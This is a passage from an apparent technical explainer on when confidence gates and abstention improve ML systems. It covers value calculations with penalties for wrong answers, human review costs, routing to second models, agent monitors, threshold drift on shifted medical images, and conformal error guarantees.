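Errors that the model repeats are harder to classify. In a test with multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues put the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option every time, the probe's score still averaged 0.67. Voting will select the same wrong answer, and asking again will probably produce it again. Wang's study of answers about company filings showed that a probe can sometimes rank unanimous answers better than the output can, but a probe that correctly flags an error still doesn't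 identify the right answer. A model that repeats a common misconception may also have learned the correct fact, so steering is still worth testing on such questions.

Other errors come from noise in the task, as with the biased coin, and no model that sees only the same inputs can correct them. A faulty answer key has a similar effect on a test score. When Xi and colleagues checked 214 trivia answers by hand, they found a correct one that the grader had rejected because the reference answer was defective. A system that changed this answer to match the reference would have scored higher by giving a wrong answer.

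## When is a gate worth using if the predictions stay as they are?

A system that can't correct the errors it flags can only give an answer or withhold it. Whether a gate is worth using then depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −*L* and an abstention 0. If *L* is 5, one wrong answer cancels out five correct ones.

### The useful band

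The average value per input is

- *a* − *L*(1 − *a*) if the system always answers;
- *a*·*t* − *L*(1 − *a*)·*f* if it uses a gate;
- 0 if it never answers.

The gate beats always answering when the errors it stops are worth more than the correct answers it loses, so *L*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) must exceed *a*(1 − *t*). Rearranged, this is

*L*(1 − *a*)/*a* > (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*)

The gate beats never answering when *a*·*t* exceeds *L*(1 − *a*)·*f*, or

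*L*(1 − *a*)/*a* < *t*/*f*

The two conditions together give a range of base accuracies in which the gate is useful. For a gate that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the limits are 1/6 and 2.25, so the range is 31% to 86% if *L* is 1 and 69% to 97% if *L* is 5. The next table gives the calculated value per 1,000 inputs.

| Base accuracy | Always answer, *L* = 1 | Gate, *L* = 1 | Always answer, *L* = 5 | Gate, *L* = 5 |
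|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 980 | 887 | 940 | 871 |
| 95% | 900 | 835 | 700 | 755 |
| 80% | 600 | 640 | −200 | 320 |
| 50% | 0 | 250 | −2,000 | −550 |
| 20% | −600 | −140 | −3,800 | −1,420 |

At 99% accuracy, the gate blocks 99 correct answers to stop six wrong ones, which isn't worth it under either penalty. At 20% accuracy, it stops 480 wrong answers but lets 320 through, and it would be better to give no answers at all.

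An answer that is right with probability *p* is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This break-even accuracy is 50% if *L* is 1 and 83% if *L* is 5. The two conditions therefore mean that a gate is useful when the answers it accepts are right more often than the break-even accuracy and the answers it withholds are right less often.

Raising *L* moves the band to higher accuracies but doesn't widen it if we measure accuracy in odds. The odds at the top of the band are always *t*(1 − *f*)/[*f*(1 − *t*)] times the odds at the bottom, or 13.5 times for this gate. Widening the band requires a better detector. For example, if the gate passed 30% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the band for *L* = 5 would start at 63% instead of 69%.

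### Moving the threshold

These bands apply to a gate with fixed acceptance rates. A stricter threshold moves the band down. The next table again assumes normally distributed scores, with an AUROC of 0.86, which fits the gate above.

| Threshold | *t* | *f* | Useful band, *L* = 1 | Useful band, *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 70% | 42–94% | 78–99% |
| Middle | 90% | 40% | 31–86% | 69–97% |
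| Strict | 50% | 6% | 11–65% | 38–90% |

The best threshold accepts an answer whenever its probability of being right exceeds the break-even accuracy, which is Chow's rule in this setting. A gate set this way never does worse than always answering or never answering, whatever the base accuracy, but its benefit can become tiny. With *L* = 5 and a base accuracy of 50%, the middle gate loses 550 points per 1,000 inputs, while the best threshold gains 108 by answering only 21% of them. At 20% accuracy, the best threshold gains about 10 points and answers fewer than 3%.

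The operator therefore has to tighten the threshold as the model gets worse, which requires knowing that it has got worse.

### Pricing human review

An abstention is rarely worth exactly 0. Suppose a reviewer takes each withheld case, is right with probability *h*, and costs *r*. A reviewed case is then worth *v* = *h* − *L*(1 − *h*) − *r*. Compared with review, giving the model's answer gains 1 − *v* if it is right and loses *L* + *v* if it is wrong. The band is therefore the same as before, with *L* replaced by

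*L*′ = (*L* + *v*)/(1 − *v*)

These examples assume *L* = 5 and a reviewer who is always right. If a review costs as much as a correct answer is worth, *v* is 0 and the band stays at 69–97%. If a review costs half as much, the band for the same gate moves up to 83–99%, and below 83% sending everything to the reviewer is better. If a review costs twice as much and every withheld case has to be reviewed, the band is 47–92%.

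In the high-stakes uses that Luo and colleagues have in mind, *L* is large, but the cost of review and *h* still matter. Here, *h* is the reviewer's accuracy on the withheld cases, which is probably lower than on all cases because many of the withheld ones are hard for people too.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example from hospital administration. As part of seeking insurer approval for treatment, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways and was right for 34.8% of them. In the proposed workflow, stays that score above a threshold proceed without review, and the rest go to manual clinical review. The last column below is calculated and values a reviewed stay at 0.

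| Threshold | Stays handled automatically | Right among those | Value per 1,000 stays, *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | −2,912 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | −263 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 8 |

The detector ranks the stays well, but because the base accuracy is so low, the gate saves reviewers at most 8% of their work before it starts to do harm. If a perfect reviewer costs half of what a correct answer is worth, the break-even accuracy rises to 92%, and even a threshold of 0.6 is too lenient. Doku did not measure how well reviewers would do on the other stays, so *v* is unknown.

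### Falling back on a default

When a shop's recommender or another ranking system abstains, it usually shows a default list, such as the most popular items. The gate is therefore useful only if that list does better than the model's ranking would have done in those cases.

Doku tested this kind of gate on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The gate measured confidence by the number of ratings available for the film, the user or both. For users the model had never seen, withholding the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the root-mean-square error (the typical size of the error in predicted ratings) from 1.057 to 1.012.

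The same kind of score failed when the model was trained on early ratings and tested on later ones. Withholding a quarter of the predictions raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. The withheld predictions must have had an error of about 1.00, so the gate discarded better predictions than it kept. According to Doku, the score failed because a count of past ratings reveals missing data but not a change in taste. Gating on disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

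These figures cover only the predictions that the gate kept. For new users, always using the default, which is each film's average rating, gave an error of 1.051 over all predictions, slightly less than the model's 1.057 without a gate. Doku does not report the combined error of the gated model and its default, so we can't tell whether the gate would have beaten the default alone.

Doku's shopping data have a similar gap. On the RetailRocket site, 4.4% of high-confidence sessions ended in a purchase, compared with 0.9% of the others. But a customer who is about to buy may do so whichever list appears. To measure the gate's value, the shop would have to show the model's list to some customers and the default list to comparable ones.

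### Passing cases to a second model

Sending the withheld cases to a second model can make the system right on more inputs, because that model may know things the first one lacks. Let *w* be the first model's accuracy on the withheld cases and *b* the second model's accuracy on the same cases. The accuracy of the whole system is then

*a* + (1 − *c*)(*b* − *w*)

Routing raises overall accuracy only if *b* is greater than *w*. This depends on how the two models perform on the withheld inputs, not on which model is more accurate overall.

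With the gate that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a second model that gets 60% of the withheld cases right has very different effects at different base accuracies:

| First model's accuracy | Cases withheld | Its accuracy on those | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.5% | 76% | 93% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 84% |
| 50% | 35% | 14% | 66% |

When the first model is 95% accurate, most of the answers that the gate withholds are right, so replacing them with the second model's answers lowers overall accuracy. When the first model is 50% accurate, the same replacement raises accuracy by 16 points. The table doesn't account for the possibility that the second model might also become less accurate on the withheld cases as inputs get harder.

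Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, studied when to route photographs of the retina to a specialist network. Their main system averages the outputs of three networks and chooses among nine diagnoses. The specialist examines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and separates glaucoma, myopia and healthy eyes. On images of these three classes from the original hospitals, the main system was right 90.6% of the time and the specialist 87.0%. They tuned a rule for using the specialist only on uncertain cases, and the best setting on held-out images was never to use it.

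On four outside collections of glaucoma photographs, the specialist's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and on healthy eyes) was 62.7%, compared with 56.1% for the main system. The tuning images did not show this advantage because they came from the hospitals where the main system was strongest. An operator who expects shifted inputs should therefore compare *b* and *w* on labeled shifted cases, if any are available.

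### Stopping a generation early

A gate can also save computation by rejecting answers before they are finished. *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) tested this on two models that draft all the tokens of an answer together and refine them over 128 steps. At several of these steps, a probe estimated the probability that the finished output would be correct. The simulated system stopped generating the answer when this estimate fell below 20%.

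Chiu and Liu report savings of 36% to 98% of the refinement steps, depending on the model and task. These percentages probably refer only to the steps in the generations that the system stopped. They can't be shares of all computation, as the results on one task show. That task asks for output in a fixed data format, and the reported saving was 98.4%, although 48.5% of the outputs would have been correct. To skip 98.4% of all steps, the probe would have had to predict failure almost every time, and it would have been right only about half the time, but its reported accuracy is 73.5%. The simulation doesn't count the computation needed to run the probe.

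When an automatic test will catch a wrong program anyway, *L* is close to 0 and a failure wastes only the computation. Finishing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds the cost of the remaining computation divided by the value of a correct answer. A 20% cutoff is therefore right only if finishing costs a fifth of what a correct answer is worth. If finishing costs a hundredth of that value, the system should continue even at a 2% chance of success. Chiu and Liu do not report how many correct outputs the system would have lost.

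The probe's predictions were right 5 to 20 percentage points more often than predictions based on confidence, measured as the entropy or top probability of the unfinished tokens. But it had limits similar to those of the probes that couldn't choose among answers to one question. When Chiu and Liu started five versions of each output and finished only the one the probe scored highest, accuracy did not improve.

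### Dropping an agent's least confident tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by operating apps or editing code. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, built a monitor that uses the model's own record. After finishing a task, the model writes a short reflection and states its confidence. The monitor then finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated similar confidence, and calculates their success rate. The model reads these records and states its confidence again. The final score is the average of the success rate and this new confidence.

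Zhang and colleagues tested four models on nine benchmarks. Dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of tasks raised the accuracy of the delivered results by an average of 4.8 points, and accuracy rose for all 36 model-benchmark pairs. Only 12 of the pairs involve agents, while the others involve reasoning, coding and questions about images.

The average base accuracy of the 36 pairs was about 67%. Dropping a tenth of a system's results raises delivered accuracy by (*a* − *w*)/9, so a gain of 4.8 points means that about 23% of the dropped results were correct. For a single system with these averages, dropping the tenth would be better than delivering everything if *L* is above 0.3, and delivering the rest would be better than delivering nothing if *L* is below 2.5. At *L* = 5, the system should drop far more than a tenth of its results.

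The largest gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 80.5% to 89.2%. The accuracy ceiling at 90% coverage is 89.4%, so nearly all the dropped tasks were failures. Zhang and colleagues note that the strongest models gained the most. The ceiling helps explain this, since dropping a tenth of the results can raise accuracy by at most a ninth of its original value. That limit is 8.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 25% of the same tasks.

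The monitor's ranking did not show the same pattern. On AppWorld, the monitor's AUROC was 0.077 above that of stated confidence for both Gemini models, despite their large difference in accuracy. The lead was 0.18 and 0.25 for two models with accuracies in between.

The monitor scores a task after the agent has finished it, when the agent may already have placed an order or changed a file. The gate can withhold the result, but it can't undo those actions. It therefore has its full value only if the agent works on a copy or someone can approve the agent's actions before they take effect.

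### When accuracy falls in use

Sourav and colleagues show what can happen when a system with a fixed threshold meets new cameras and patients. Using held-out images from the original hospitals, they set a threshold on the main system's top probability to reach 95% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to test images from the same hospitals and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. (They counted any diagnosis that an outside collection doesn't contain as an error.)

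| | Original hospitals | JSIEC | RFMiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 656 | 260 | 1,300 |
| Accuracy without the gate | 90.9% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Coverage with the gate | 88% | 67% | 59% |
| Selective accuracy | 94.7% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Right answers accepted, *t* (calculated) | 92% | 74% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted, *f* (calculated) | 51% | 44% | 47% |

The threshold nearly met its target on the original hospitals' images but missed it by 10 percentage points on JSIEC and 28.5 on RFMiD, even though the system answered fewer cases there. If *L* is 5, the gated system scores 600 points per 1,000 images on the original hospitals' images, 67 on JSIEC and −596 on RFMiD. On RFMiD, using the gate is still much better than always answering, but worse than giving no diagnoses at all.

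The formulas help separate the effect of lower base accuracy from that of a worse ranking. If *t* and *f* had stayed at their original values, selective accuracy would have been about 86% on JSIEC and 71% on RFMiD, so lower base accuracy explains most of the missed target. But coverage would have been about 82% and 74%, well above the observed 67% and 59%. The rest of the lost coverage comes from right answers that now score below the threshold. Confidence ranked answers less well on the outside images, with an AUROC of 0.75 on JSIEC and 0.68 on RFMiD, compared with 0.87 on the original images.

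A new threshold can restore some of the accuracy. The system could have answered 51.5% of JSIEC images and 14.1% of RFMiD images with 90% accuracy. Sourav and colleagues calculated these figures using the correct diagnoses of the test images, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

Diagnostic thresholds drift in the same way as abstention thresholds. One version of the system, which combined the main networks with the specialist, used a threshold meant to correctly identify 90% of healthy eyes. On REFUGE, an outside collection, it identified only 26%. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.885 for separating glaucoma from healthy eyes, and a threshold that correctly identified 90% of the healthy eyes would have detected 70% of the eyes with glaucoma. Finding that threshold requires labelled photographs from the new source.

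Without labels, an operator can still watch coverage. A drop from 88% to 67% or 59% is a clear warning that something has changed, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen. Coverage differs by 8 points between the two outside collections, while selective accuracy differs by 18.5. Coverage could also stay the same while accuracy falls, if the model is as confident in its new errors as it was in its right answers.

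Adjusting the probabilities without labels isn't dependable either. Sourav and colleagues tried to correct for a different mix of diseases by estimating that mix from unlabelled images. The correction lowered the main system's excess AURC on JSIEC but raised it on RFMiD.

### A guarantee from labelled data

Sourav and colleagues' threshold came with no guarantee, even for the original hospitals. Labelled data can provide one, as in the experiments by Geifman and El-Yaniv and by Gogulapati described earlier. The usual method works like this:

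1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training. Score the model's answer to each and mark it right or wrong.
2. For each of *N* candidate thresholds, count the accepted answers, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Find the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors in *m* answers would occur with probability only δ/*N*. This is the upper limit for that threshold.
4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target error rate, choose the one with the highest coverage.

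The upper limit in step 3 is the value of *r* that solves

Σ C(*m*, *i*) *r*^*i* (1 − *r*)^(*m* − *i*) = δ/*N*

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *m*. Dividing δ by *N* allows for the chance that one of many thresholds looks good by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps the true error rate below the target.

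If there are no errors, the left side is (1 − *r*)^*m*. To show with 95% probability that one threshold chosen beforehand has an error rate under 5%, an operator needs 59 accepted answers, all of them correct. Gogulapati tried 315 thresholds, which raises the number to the 171 mentioned earlier.

When base accuracy is low, collecting such evidence takes many inputs. If the gate accepts 14% of inputs, about 420 have to arrive before it has accepted 59. To check a fixed threshold, the operator needs to label only the accepted cases, but choosing a new threshold takes more labels.

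*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a task with very low accuracy, identifying molecules from mass spectra (measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments). The paper's main model ranks the right molecule first for 13% of spectra. If the target error rate is 10%, it could answer at most 15% of them, even with a perfect detector. The system would keep the rejected identifications as low-confidence suggestions, which an expert could check.

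Even when the model was 13% accurate, the probability it gave its top candidate detected errors nearly as well as the best detector that Jürgens and colleagues tried. On a scale from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one, that probability scored 0.37, and the best detector, a measure of uncertainty that combined five models, scored 0.35. Distances from the training data scored 0.98, barely better than random.

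The guarantee assumes that the spectra are independent. But the 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, and the model's errors on spectra of the same molecule are probably correlated. If so, the labelled sample is effectively smaller than the number of spectra suggests, and the limits are too optimistic for new molecules. Splitting the data by molecule would be a stricter test.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted labelled cases is no higher than the target, α. If removing any single case barely moves the threshold, the error rate on a new case should be close to α. The guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a poor threshold.

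With 1,000 labelled ImageNet images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated the allowance for this instability, β, at only 0.006. Selective accuracy was just under 90% without the allowance and slightly above 90% when the target was tightened to include it. A method with a high-probability guarantee, like the one above, was much more conservative.

The printed bound on selective accuracy, 1 − α − β, seems to leave out a division by coverage, *c*. The proof bounds excess errors as a share of all inputs, so the allowance as a share of accepted inputs is β/*c*. The difference is small at high coverage. At 10% coverage, which may be the most a weak model can reach, a β of 0.6 percentage points becomes an allowance of 6 percentage points.

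Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The second needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, would not change the probability of the data. The first, in the form given here, also needs them to be independent. A new camera or a different mix of patients means the cases no longer come from the same source. The small probability δ covers only bad luck in drawing the labelled sample, not a change like this. A larger sample from the original hospitals wouldn't help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

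### What abstaining costs

In the eye study, the gate withheld diagnoses for 120 of every 1,000 images from the original hospitals, and about 76 of those diagnoses were correct. On RFMiD, it withheld 410 per 1,000, of which about 183 were correct. If withheld diagnoses are discarded, patients lose the correct ones. If the cases go to a doctor instead, the patients wait longer and the doctor spends time reviewing them.

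The doctor can run out of time for reviews just when the gate is most needed. A clinic that sends 1,000 photographs a week through the system and expects 120 to need review would receive about 330 if the photographs resembled JSIEC's and 410 if they resembled RFMiD's. Reviewers could fall behind or check each image less carefully, which lowers *h*. The clinic could instead loosen the threshold to reduce reviews, but more errors would then pass. With a limit of 200 reviews per 1,000 images, the diagnoses the system gives would be about 83% accurate on JSIEC and 62% on RFMiD. Anyone planning a gate should plan for the share of images it would withhold at the lowest accuracy they expect, and decide beforehand what happens when the review queue is full.

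The gate may also withhold cases mainly from certain groups, and abstention can even lower accuracy in the groups the model serves worst, as the chest X-ray example suggested. Some of the imbalance arises even if the gate passes the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, in every group. Suppose the model is right for 95% of one group of patients and 60% of another, and the gate passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in both. It then withholds 12.5% of cases in the first group and 30% in the second.

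| | 95% accurate group | 60% accurate group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 12.5% | 30% |
| Selective accuracy | 98% | 77% |
| Value per 1,000 patients, *L* = 5 | 755 | −260 |

The second group gets fewer answers, and the answers it gets are wrong about ten times as often. If the groups are equally large, the gate has a positive value overall because the first group gains more than the second loses. A stricter threshold for the second group would reduce the harm from wrong answers but withhold even more answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those patients receive instead. Prompt access to a specialist might leave them better off than the first group, while a long wait would add to their disadvantage.
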